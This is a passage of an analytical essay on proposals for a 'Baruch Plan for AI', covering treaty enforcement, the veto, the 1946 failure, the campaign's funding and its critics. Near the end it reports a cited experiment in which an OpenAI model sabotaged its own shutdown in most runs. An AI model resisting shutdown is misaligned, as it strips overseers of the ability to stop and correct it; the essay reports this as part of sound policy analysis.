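Some supporters of a ban accept the risk of war. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher of MIRI lists sanctions and the destruction of a violator's infrastructure among the possible penalties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats a superintelligence project in a country outside the treaty as no less dangerous than a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons, and calls on governments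 to respond accordingly. On this view, punishment may lead to war, as the objection says, but failing to punish would be worse. The threat works only if the other side believes that the governments making it hold this view. A president who thought the danger was one in a hundred would be unlikely to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

A vote can also matter when it doesn't settle who is stronger. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council and so could not veto its response. The Council recommended military help for South Korea, and sixteen countries sent troops under the UN flag. The absence of a veto made it easier for other governments to join. The case also fits the objection, because the war lasted three years and drew in China.

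Baruch's suggestion of punishing individuals is another way around the objection. Under the US Constitution, which Guerreschi takes as his model, federal courts can convict a person without an army being sent against that person's state. An AI treaty could make it a crime to work on a forbidden project, and scientists who did so would risk arrest whenever they travelled abroad. But the courts at Nuremberg could try German leaders only because the Allies had defeated and occupied Germany. The leaders of a great power would be safe from trial as long as they stayed at home.

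These replies weaken the objection when a government is divided or uncertain about its project, because losing trading partners or some of its best researchers might be enough to change its decision. The objection still holds for a government determined to finish, which would accept those losses.

### A secret project in a permanent member

Suppose a permanent member of the Security Council has hidden 20,000 H100s at an undeclared underground site and is using them to train what its own engineers describe as a step towards superintelligence. At very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about fourteen hours. If the government aimed for 10²⁶, the run would take about two months. After two weeks, a defector brings out documents, but the government claims the site is used for weather forecasting. The rest of the world then has about six weeks before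 the run ends.

Under the current UN Charter, a permanent member of the Security Council could veto sanctions over its own AI project. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions, which need nine of the fifteen votes and no permanent member against. No rule in the Charter forbids training an AI system, so the Council would also first have to decide that the project threatened international peace. The General Assembly could condemn the project and recommend penalties, but it could not impose them. Other countries could impose their own sanctions, or attack the site and claim self-defence, which many lawyers would dispute because nobody had yet used the system to attack anyone. The training run would probably finish before these disputes were settled.

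Under Baruch's terms, the treaty would make it a clear offence to operate a dangerous project without a licence. If it also reserved large AI clusters for the international authority, an undeclared site would be illegal even if it were only running weather forecasts. The Security Council would vote, and the accused government could not veto the decision. Its allies on the Council could still vote against or abstain, so the accusers would need to find nine votes. The penalty would then take effect without further bargaining, because the treaty would already have fixed it.

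A government could sign a treaty promising not to use its veto and then use it anyway. Its vote would probably still count, because the UN Charter sets the Security Council's voting rules and takes precedence over other treaties. A secure waiver would need an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Even then, other countries would have to carry out the penalties, and the penalized government might ignore them for six weeks. Baruch thought in terms of twelve months, which would have left time for sanctions to hurt and for other countries to prepare for war.

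Under a majority-rule AI authority such as the one the Association proposes, the outcome depends on whether the accused state has joined. The United States and China can join only if both do, so until then the authority has no power over either. If the culprit were a member such as Britain or France, the others could vote to expose the project and cut the country off from the shared laboratory, its technology and its dividends, though the Association doesn't propose this penalty. It would hurt more if the laboratory had become a world leader. A superpower that had joined would have more votes with which to resist. It would also have an obvious motive to leave if it were under investigation, and in its outline of the Initiative the Association doesn't say whether members may do so.

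The last possibility is a treaty that depends on the United States and China. The clearest public example is MIRI's draft agreement, which is not labeled a Baruch Plan. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would decide by unanimous consensus. The council would have to approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of sites where one side suspects cheating, and either member could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body.

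This arrangement would work best if the violator were Russia, Britain or France. That government could still veto sanctions in the Security Council, but the two superpowers could together cut off its supply of chips, and few other countries would want to defy both. This might stop the project without formal punishment. The smaller powers would notice that the superpowers were exempt from the same treatment.

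If the culprit were the United States or China, it could refuse to approve the inspection, so the Executive Council could not officially establish what was happening underground. The technical body's director-general could make emergency changes to key thresholds for up to thirty days, but a stricter limit would not stop a government that was already ignoring the old one. The other superpower could impose its own sanctions, destroy the site, or leave the agreement and resume work. It would have the same options without a treaty, though the agreement's monitoring would have given it a better chance of finding the site.

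A unanimity rule may be necessary to get both the United States and China to sign, and each might keep to the agreement for fear that the other would leave. But the rule would still give each superpower the protection that Baruch wanted to remove. Guerreschi, who now depends on Trump and Xi for a treaty, has not said in his appeals whether either of them should be able to block a finding against his own country.

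## Whether a different treaty process could avoid the failure of 1946

Guerreschi's remedy for the failure of 1946 is a different way of making treaties. He set out the argument in spring 2024 in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva* and repeated it that June in his keynote. It has three steps:

1. The Baruch Plan failed because each permanent member of the Security Council had to approve it, so any one of them could stop it.
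2. A constituent assembly decides by majority or supermajority, so no single state can stop it.
3. An AI treaty that an assembly drafted could therefore succeed.

It is not yet clear that a different treaty process could avoid the failure of 1946. If several obstacles were each enough to block the Baruch Plan, removing one would not have saved it. Even if a proposal won a vote, states that voted against it or did not take part might not obey the result.

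### From Annapolis to Philadelphia

Guerreschi's model is the making of the US Constitution. Under the Articles of Confederation, ratified in 1781, all thirteen states had to consent to any change in the common rules. Rhode Island used that power in 1782 to block an import duty that Congress needed to pay its debts. According to the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, many states realised that the Articles could not protect their economy or their security.

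In September 1786, delegates met at Annapolis, Maryland, to discuss trade. Virginia had invited all the states, but delegates from only five arrived in time. Guerreschi instead describes two states inviting three others. The delegates were too few to settle anything, so they called for a larger convention, which met in Philadelphia the following May. Each state delegation had one vote and the majority decided. Congress had asked only for amendments to the Articles of Confederation, but in just under four months the delegates wrote a new constitution, which would take effect once nine states had ratified it. The ninth did so in June 1788.

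The ratification of the US Constitution is a good example of Guerreschi's argument that states can get around a veto by writing new rules. The holdouts joined afterwards, North Carolina in 1789 and Rhode Island in 1790.

The details are less encouraging for an AI treaty. The Constitution bound only the states that ratified it. Rhode Island, which had boycotted Philadelphia, ratified after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade. The threat worked because Rhode Island was tiny and depended on its neighbours. Virginia and New York were so important that a union without them might not have lasted, and they were still undecided when the ninth state ratified. Both then voted yes by narrow margins.

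Guerreschi also cites Switzerland, whose constitution of 1848 did bind cantons that had voted against it. The cantons in the majority could impose it because they had defeated most of the others in a civil war the year before.

He was not the first to connect 1787 with AI. According to the Trustless Computing Association, Altman called the Philadelphia convention a "platonic ideal" for making an AI treaty in March 2023. That October, *Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* defended Altman against the suspicion that he was joking or lying and likened his calls to those of Baruch, another business leader who wanted a global organisation.

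### How the assembly would vote

In the Association's 2024 design, votes in the assembly would depend mainly on population and GDP, but the influence of GDP would shrink to zero as the gap in literacy and internet access closed. Citizens would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates under uniform rules, and a lottery would choose another 5 per cent. Governments would presumably appoint the rest, though the Association doesn't say so. States that joined early would have extra votes for a time. Everyone would negotiate over a single draft, which would avoid a contest between rival texts.

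If every country joined and population and GDP counted equally, the United States would have about 15 per cent of the votes, since it has about 4 per cent of the world's people and 26 per cent of its output. China, with about 17 per cent of each, would have about 17 per cent of the votes. Together they would fall just short of the third needed to block a two-thirds majority. Once GDP no longer counted, the American share would drop to about 4 per cent, less than a quarter of India's.

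Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve a treaty containing that rule. In China, the Communist Party, which has never let citizens directly elect a national legislature, would have to let them elect delegates to an international one.

In January 2025 Guerreschi proposed adapting the model for "geopolitical realism". China, the United States and other powerful states would have more say in drafting the treaty and a larger share of the power and wealth it created. This might make them more likely to join, but it would also bring the process closer to the bargaining among great powers that he wanted to replace.

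He also admits that the American precedent has flaws, writing in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* on his website that concentrated wealth and new media have let a few people distort American elections and public debate. He recommends safeguards that constitution-writers have developed since 1787, such as periodic revision of the charter. These would help if a world body had too much power, but they would not bring in a state that refuses to join.

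### What stopped agreement in 1946

Most of historians' explanations for the failure concern what the United States and the Soviet Union wanted and feared. Zaidi and Dafoe reviewed this history for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. Their account covers American decisions more fully because historians have written much less about Soviet ones.

The order of the stages gave Moscow one reason to refuse. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its ore. Under the plan, it would have had to give up both before the United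 States decided whether to continue.

Inspection was harder still to agree on, because a system open enough to reassure the Americans would also have helped them choose bombing targets, for which their planners lacked intelligence in the late 1940s. Several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

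Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take such risks. After August 1945 Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. In Washington, many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against much larger Soviet forces, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years.

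Domestic politics also affected the offer. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Truman gave him the power to make policy and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and Zaidi and Dafoe count his ego among the reasons he wrote his own version, which included the veto waiver.

On the veto, Zaidi and Dafoe come close to reversing Guerreschi's explanation. They criticise Baruch for fixating on the veto, which they, like Acheson, regard as strategically irrelevant. Baruch may also have left himself little room to compromise by overselling the issue to the American public.

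Majority voting would have weakened the Soviet position. The United States and its allies had most of the votes in the UN, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control body to be "in reality, probably… American". Moscow valued the veto because it expected to be outvoted, so an assembly without one would have given Stalin another reason to stay away. Today the United States might fear the same, since it could not count on a majority in an assembly of the world's states.

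Guerreschi is right in a looser sense, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves write that people understood the Soviet abstention of December 1946 as an effective veto. But this veto came from the Soviet Union's power and its freedom not to sign, which different voting rules would not have changed.

Zaidi and Dafoe don't think that better-informed and more open policymaking would have saved the Baruch Plan. They consider much larger changes that might have. Stalin could have died in autumn 1945, leaving successors who would settle for a junior role. The United States and the Soviet Union could have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or equal military strength. Their leaders could have worried much more about a nuclear arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe didn't assess a constituent assembly, and they warn that 1946 is a single case, but a new voting procedure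 would have been a small change compared with the ones they consider.

Some conditions are better today. The United States and China are closer to equality in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, which should make a balanced agreement easier to find. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers know more about each other and have less sharply opposed interests than those of 1946. These conditions are better reasons for hope than the assembly, and they would help any kind of negotiation.

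### Broad support and its limits

The same history gives campaigners some encouragement. Zaidi and Dafoe find it "amazing" that international control got as far as it did, and conclude that schemes that normally look naive or extreme can win broad support, even from sceptics, and become official policy. It helps if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed, as was the case in 1946, just after the Second World War. Scientists who had worked on the bomb also organised to support the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

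In his keynote, Guerreschi argued that the plans of 1946 came about "not so much because of Hiroshima" as because Oppenheimer and other scientists foresaw how the weapons would spread and grow. If he is right, governments might act on AI without waiting for a catastrophe.

An earlier episode counts against this. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of a nuclear arms race and urged Roosevelt to begin talks on international control. He left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mainly raised the concern that he might be a security risk. Less than two years later, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, the US government itself proposed international control.

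Much of the support for international control was also shallow. Baruch and his team wanted it only if the United States made no substantial concessions, and they gave up when the Soviet Union rejected their terms. Other officials' enthusiasm changed with how flexible the Soviets seemed and how well American weapons work seemed to be going. The Coalition's current plan depends on a dozen powerful people backing a treaty for different reasons, so it could lose their support in the same way.

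Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that pursuing cooperation can be risky, even when talks never produce a treaty. For the United States, negotiating weakened the bomb's diplomatic leverage and risked revealing how few bombs it had. It also raised public hopes that the administration might have to disappoint. Direct American talks with Moscow in December 1945 offended Britain and especially France. The Soviet Union risked exposing its plants to attack, and openness to foreigners could have undermined the regime. Zaidi and Dafoe advise supporters of cooperation to understand such risks so they can reduce them. Comparable risks for AI might include an inspector copying a model's weights, or a president announcing a treaty before the other side has agreed to anything.

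### Powers that stay away

In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva*, Guerreschi calls the participation or approval of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council "very important and even essential", but says it should be "the end goal and not the starting-point". He doesn't claim that an assembly can bind a state that refuses to join, so his argument depends on whether the great powers would want to join something that smaller states had started.

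He expects benefits to attract them. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, from June 2024, proposes giving early members advanced AI from the shared laboratory, control over their own digital systems and a stronger position in dealing with rival initiatives. Any state could join at any stage, including during periodic reviews of the charter. The Trustless Computing Association adds that AI will produce such abundance that states will have less reason to hoard it, and asks how the United States could oppose the process that created its own constitution.

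The offer could attract middle-sized countries, but it is weaker for the United States and China, which already have what the laboratory would be trying to build. In March 2024 the Association consulted diplomats from four African and South American states with a combined population of 120 million, about 1.5 per cent of the world's. American politicians often revere the Constitution while rejecting treaties that would let foreigners outvote them.

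Under another of the Association's rules, the United States and China could join only together. This would reassure both, since neither would have to accept limits while its rival remained free. But each could then veto the other's membership by not joining, even though the process is meant to abolish the veto.

In his keynote, Guerreschi pointed to the International Criminal Court as proof that small states and NGOs can start an important treaty. The World Federalist Movement and Trinidad and Tobago began the effort, about 1,600 NGOs joined it, and 124 states signed up. The United States, China and Russia are not members, but the court can still do useful work because convicting one country's war criminals doesn't depend on convicting another's. A ban on superintelligence, however, could be defeated by a single project outside it.

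The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer test. A UN conference where no state had a veto adopted it with 122 votes in favor. No nuclear-armed state took part, and none has joined the treaty since. Removing the veto allowed states to finish a treaty on the weapons Baruch had wanted to control, but the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

### Two leaders first

By early 2026 Guerreschi had largely accepted this objection. In his appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that everything depends on Trump and Xi because Xi was "not likely to agree to a treaty led by others" and Trump "surely won't". If a treaty is useless without both of them, they have to lead it themselves.

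This argument is stronger than the one based on 1787 because it begins with the states that could defeat the treaty. It also contradicts the earlier strategy of starting with smaller states.

It is less clear whether Guerreschi has abandoned the assembly or only postponed it. The appeal still promises "a more effective treaty-making model" than the one used in 1946, and he wants Trump and Xi to "co-lead" a global treaty, which leaves room for other states. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI says its *Strategic Memo* includes detailed frameworks for making the treaty. But neither the appeal nor the Coalition's progress reports mention an assembly, majority voting or any role for other governments in drafting the treaty.

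The answer depends on whether other governments could change the treaty's text. If Trump and Xi agreed only to call an assembly and accept its decisions, the model of 1787 would survive as a second stage. But two leaders who could settle the terms between themselves would have little reason to submit them to a vote they might lose. If either could walk out when the vote went against him, each would keep the veto that the assembly was supposed to remove. The assembly could still come later, but Guerreschi can no longer argue that it avoids the need for great-power consent at the start.

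His own January 2025 objections to a deal between the superpowers also still apply. The main one is that other states would resist bans they had not helped write. France's reaction in 1945 suggests that even allies would resent being left out.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for the new strategy than the Baruch Plan. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a common draft, other governments won some changes to it, and nearly every country eventually joined. But the treaty mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the two sponsors kept theirs. The Coalition, like Baruch, wants the sponsors themselves to stop, which is much harder to achieve by the same method.

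### How researchers use the failure

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that researchers tend to treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning. One of these works, a study for the research organisation RAND by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union rejected it, seeing the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The study concludes that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

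The RAND study also compares the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Hatz reports. That treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. On this view, the Coalition would face the same problem whether it pursued an assembly or a deal. Guerreschi could reply that a superintelligence that escaped control would already be a common danger to the United States and China. But experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control is, whereas leaders in the 1960s could see that the other side's missiles would reach them.

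Researchers use the plan's history as a source of ideas as well as warnings. Hatz says that radical proposals from the past widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. She cites work by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control while acknowledging that it would limit national sovereignty. She also argues that comparing the two technologies is useful even where they differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not suit AI. If AI is too unlike atomic energy for the Baruch Plan to be a model, the plan's failure is also weaker evidence that an AI version would fail.

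In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe three dangers of an American race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and humans might lose control of the winner's AI. They see little evidence that China is racing yet, but think it might start if American rhetoric convinced it that a race was on. They mention an international research monopoly like those in the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans as one possible remedy, but say such proposals face "some of the same obstacles" that have long troubled atomic control, without explaining which. They cite earlier work for this, including the RAND study and Zaidi and Dafoe, so the paper shows that the judgement is spreading among researchers but adds no new evidence for it.

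Rendall and colleagues prefer joint research on AI safety, starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. No state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it, even without a treaty or a vote. They cite as precedent the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. Sharing more complicated technology is harder. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that cooperation on complex nuclear safety systems required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

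One objection to this kind of proposal is Guerreschi's claim that a safe technique is useless unless every leading laboratory has to adopt it. Rendall and colleagues think other states would probably adopt a working method by choice, but they also argue that AI developers who ignore safety can move faster and may reach superintelligence first. If so, a country in a close race might know about a safe method and still not use it. Permissive action links put the Soviet Union at very little disadvantage in its competition with the United States, whereas a country could lose its lead by using a safety method that delayed a new AI model by six months.

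## How the calls were received

The phrase "Baruch Plan for AI" has drawn very little public reaction. Both inside and outside universities, people have argued much more about the 1946 plan than about calls to repeat it. The Coalition has attracted a few small grants and a handful of comments. International control of AI in general has drawn plenty of criticism, but most of the critics were thinking of the IAEA as the model.

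### Funders

By its own account, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had received a total of $70,000 by autumn 2026. The money came from two donors, and the Coalition was seeking much more.

| When | Source | Dollars | Outcome, by the Coalition's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | First appeal on Manifund | 0 | Closed unfunded |
| February 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 60,000 | Received |
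| October 2025 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | 10,000 | Received |
| About June 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 45,000 | Notice of an award, missing from the later total |
| Autumn 2026 | New appeal on Manifund | 30,000 | Sought, to cover 90 days |
| Autumn 2026 | Institutional funders | About 800,000 | Sought, to cover 18 months |

The 45,000 dollars may not yet have arrived in the autumn, or the Coalition may have counted only what it had already spent. Either way, the sums are hard to reconcile with its reported spending of about 7,500 dollars a month. At that rate, 70,000 dollars lasts a little over nine months, but the Coalition had been operating for about twenty months since the first grant. Unpaid work probably explains much of the difference. The 800,000 dollars would raise monthly spending about sixfold.

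A modest appeal by the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI drew no donations or comments. The coalition wanted to pay one full-time person and about 400 dollars a month for digital services. Until then it had depended on volunteers, three of whom had put in 4,200 dollars of their own.

Kidd's grant is the only one from a named individual, and he has not explained it on the page. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant as advocacy for AI safety and asked Kidd for more context, which Kidd promised to provide the next day. A year later Guerreschi was still asking for the write-up, which he said would be "the most useful thing on this page". He was probably right, since a funder's reasons would be the closest thing to an outside assessment of the campaign.

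The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives mostly to work on AI risk, and its grants to the Coalition are small by its standards. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 34.33 million dollars in recommendations for that year's main round, including about 1.6 million for MIRI and 2 million for the AI Futures Project, though some of that money depended on matching donations. Both organizations have published their own designs for controlling AI. The Coalition isn't on the list, but this doesn't contradict its account, because the fund also makes grants outside the main round and the list covers only "most" of the recommendations.

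Jaan Tallinn, one of the five prominent people on Guerreschi's list, funded that round. If the Coalition's grant also came from him, it is better evidence of his sympathy than Guerreschi's remark that he "suggested" a Baruch Plan on a podcast. It would still be weak evidence that he wants such a plan, since twelve evaluators advised him on the 2025 round and a funder can support a treaty campaign because he thinks the subject deserves more attention.

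### Forum readers

Guerreschi introduced the Coalition to LessWrong on 30 January 2025 and invited readers to criticise its approach. The post received a score of 11 and no comments. Established members' votes count for more on that forum, so perhaps only a few people voted.

The Coalition did worse with its first pitch to the Effective Altruism Forum, in late summer 2025, which scored minus 11 and also drew no comments. It addressed readers who compare charities by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Guerreschi put the chance of influencing Trump at 5 to 15 per cent and the chance that Trump would then succeed at 10 to 30 per cent. He gave the overall chance of success as 1 to 3 per cent. He called the expected value "essentially infinite" on the grounds that success would prevent human extinction.

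If the benefit is treated as infinite, any project with any chance of success looks unbeatable. Guerreschi put conventional advocacy's chance of success at about 0.1 per cent and called its expected value "near zero". He then wrote that his own campaign would beat almost anything else even at 0.1 per cent. His campaign was much cheaper, but that can't make the same probability of the same outcome almost worthless in one case and almost infinitely valuable in the other.

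He also wrote that the Coalition would shut down unless it raised 60,000 dollars by 25 September. It reported only Kidd's 10,000 dollars that autumn, but it kept operating and toured the United States in October.

The longer appeal of early 2026 finally started a discussion on LessWrong, though mostly about Trump. One reader thought the Coalition should work to remove him from office instead. The reader argued that AI companies could spend far more than any campaign to influence his policy, and that a president who had rejected treaties would probably keep rejecting them. Guerreschi answered that removal was very unlikely, and that if it happened, Vance would take over and might be even easier to persuade.

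The same reader criticized the Coalition's list of 22 reasons why Trump might agree, saying that several treated evidence that he wouldn't as evidence that he would. One reason was that Trump needed a dramatic achievement because his approval ratings were low. The reader compared this to expecting a gambler to start making good bets because he was deep in debt.

The objection is sound and applies beyond that list. In January 2026, two days after the US defence secretary announced a plan for an "AI-first" military, the Coalition published a blog post arguing that the plan made a treaty more likely. A crisis can push rivals to negotiate, as the Cuban missile crisis did. But if the Coalition treats both friendly and hostile moves by Washington as good news, it has no way of finding out that its strategy isn't working.

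Another reader liked the idea, thought the whole approach was badly under-resourced and planned to donate, but doubted that people who were "odd and not-well-connected" could persuade the powerful. Guerreschi replied that he had grown up among the very wealthy in Italy, had come second in a national golf championship and had spent years in Miami Beach. He also cited the October tour, which was evidence that he could get meetings, but the reader had asked whether he could change the minds of people like Vance.

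### Critics in the press and the think tanks

The Economist's columnist was one of the few journalists to react to the plan's name. After describing how Clark had brought it up, the columnist moved on from the 1946 plan to regulation in general, arguing that it "tends to reinforce existing market structures" because the largest companies can most easily afford to comply. Microsoft and Google would benefit, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which they had invested. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, would lose out. According to talk in Silicon Valley, their models could nearly match the leading ones at hundredths of the cost. Clark told the columnist that open-source AI was a "very troubling concept" because nobody could control who used it.

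The columnist accepted that the dangers might fully justify new rules, and concluded that the desires for safety and profit might for once be aligned. This is a reason to check who benefits from a proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

The suspicion fits some designs for controlling AI better than others. It fits licensing well, since a big company can afford audits that would ruin a small one. It also fits a ban on large training runs if owners may keep using their existing models, because the companies with the best ones would keep their lead. Ownership on Baruch's terms would hurt the leading companies most, because they would have to hand their most valuable work to a public body. The suspicion applies more to the Coalition's proposed laboratory, because its private partners would profit from it.

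Most of the debate in 2023 was about a different model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That May, OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA" that could inspect the most advanced systems, require audits and restrict their use. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that if the alarmists were right about AI and tried "an IAEA-style solution", then "we're already doomed".

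A supporter of the Baruch Plan could agree with Watson, since Acheson's committee had also doubted inspection, and see the IAEA's weakness as a reason to create a stronger body. But governments rejected the stronger body and created the IAEA. The agency's record is also better than "doomed" implies, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them.

Ian Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepted that the IAEA's safeguards provide confidence that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but he doubted that the model would suit AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected to the comparison itself because they thought that talk of AI as an existential threat on the scale of nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. Their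 complaint applies more strongly to a campaign named after the Baruch Plan, since the name makes people think of the bomb before they hear what the campaign proposes.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, discussed the limitations of such an agency more sympathetically. He began with the risks governments had acknowledged at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, including that a country might use an advanced system to develop biological weapons. An agency that only checked how companies trained their models might miss this, because the country could use a model that had passed every check.

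In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage named access as one of the two main things the agency would need to do its job. Inspectors would have to know where the largest data centres were, make sure nobody was removing chips or smuggling out a model's weights on a thumb drive, and audit the systems inside. This would provide the licensing and inspection part of the Baruch Plan, but the owners would keep their data centres.

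Not all critics of an "IAEA for AI" wanted a weaker body. Watson's argument could lead to a more powerful one, whereas Afina and Lewis wanted people to stop reasoning about AI by analogy with nuclear weapons. Campaigners can't count the whole debate as opposition to a Baruch Plan, or calls for an "IAEA for AI" as support for one.

Another argument is that the world has changed in favour of a broader coalition. An article from CIRSD, an international relations think tank, points out that the American share of world output has fallen from more than half in 1945 to slightly less than a quarter, and that other countries have shown they can take the initiative. This supports the Coalition's original plan to start with smaller states more than its current plan to start with Trump. According to the same article, however, the United States is still strong in AI.

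### Two readings of China's position

Two papers from the summer of 2026, neither of which mentions the Baruch Plan, start from the fact that China is behind the United States in AI but reach opposite conclusions about a treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They think China wants an agreement because it would slow down the leading country, and they expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce the treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would decide whether anyone in China had to obey it. They put the likelihood that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

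They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme to share civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes helped countries build weapons. They recommend that the United States and its allies cut off China's access to chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled staff, and develop AI as fast as possible.

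The argument about cheating is serious, and Baruch would have recognised it. He didn't trust promises, so he wanted penalties that no one could veto. The Treaty of Versailles also supports his side in one respect. Dodge and Hochberg say it failed because the other powers saw the violations but lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped.

Their case against verification is less consistent. They say that inspectors can't count or cap computing power, model weights or engineering talent, yet their own policy would require governments to track chips, including those already sold, and to police who rents computing power in the cloud. They report that this isn't working well. Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly went to an undisclosed destination, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can't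 close these gaps, China will get the chips despite this policy. If they can, they can probably also count the chips in a data centre whose owner has agreed to admit inspectors.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when not instructed to allow it. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", but recommend moving as quickly as possible. They don't explain why speed would be safe if the danger came from the American systems. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the experiment and the Atoms for Peace example, though this doesn't affect the relevance of either.

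The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, agrees that China is behind and argues that China therefore needs an agreement now. He compares the American lead to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson worries that Xi might seize control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the supply of advanced chips, before the United States could attack China's computer systems. He wants the two countries to use their joint dominance of AI to stop others from getting models as powerful as Mythos, much as the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

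Ferguson admits that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up. He thinks China is different because it is vulnerable to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was vulnerable too, when only the United States had the bomb and some American generals wanted to use it first. It responded by building its own bomb and rejecting Baruch's terms. Ferguson praises the Truman administration's self-restraint in those years without mentioning the offer it made in 1946. That offer is the best available test of his argument, and the Soviet rejection of it counts against him.

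His proposal would still be easier for China to accept than Baruch's was for Stalin, because China would keep its own advanced AI. But letting China keep it also means the proposal falls short of what the Coalition wants.

The disagreement between the two papers is also relevant to the Coalition's claim that Trump is the only obstacle, since Dodge and Hochberg regard China's calls for global governance as a trailing power's attempt to write the rules. A draft treaty that asked China to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres would test its willingness to accept such governance better than Xi's speeches do.

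### The 77 per cent

Guerreschi's strongest evidence of public support is his claim, repeated in his 2026 appeal, that 77 per cent of US voters support "a strong international AI treaty". He also writes there that 63 per cent think it likely that humans will lose control of AI, and that 53 per cent think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. He doesn't give the pollster, date or question for these figures. The 77 per cent figure was already in the Coalition's pitch of late summer 2025, so it can't reflect the events of 2026, although he presents it as part of an opportunity that is opening now.

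Without the wording of the poll question, it is unclear what those voters supported. Someone might support a treaty that restrained China but object to Chinese inspectors in a Texas data centre. The phrase "strong international AI treaty" doesn't refer to an international owner, penalties or the veto, so even a poll that used that exact phrase would not have measured support for a Baruch Plan.

The polls Ferguson cites are about regulation. In one, two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's rapid development and 76 per cent thought it needed regulation. Among Trump's voters, 60 per cent were worried and almost 80 per cent wanted more regulation. In another, two-thirds of people aged 18 to 29 wanted a slower pace. These results support the Coalition's view that concern about AI crosses party lines. They also give a Republican president some political reason to act, though he could satisfy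 most of those voters with domestic rules.

So far the public has had more effect locally than nationally. According to Ferguson, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects in 2025, worth $156 billion, though people who object to a building near their homes may have no view about superintelligence.

### Governments

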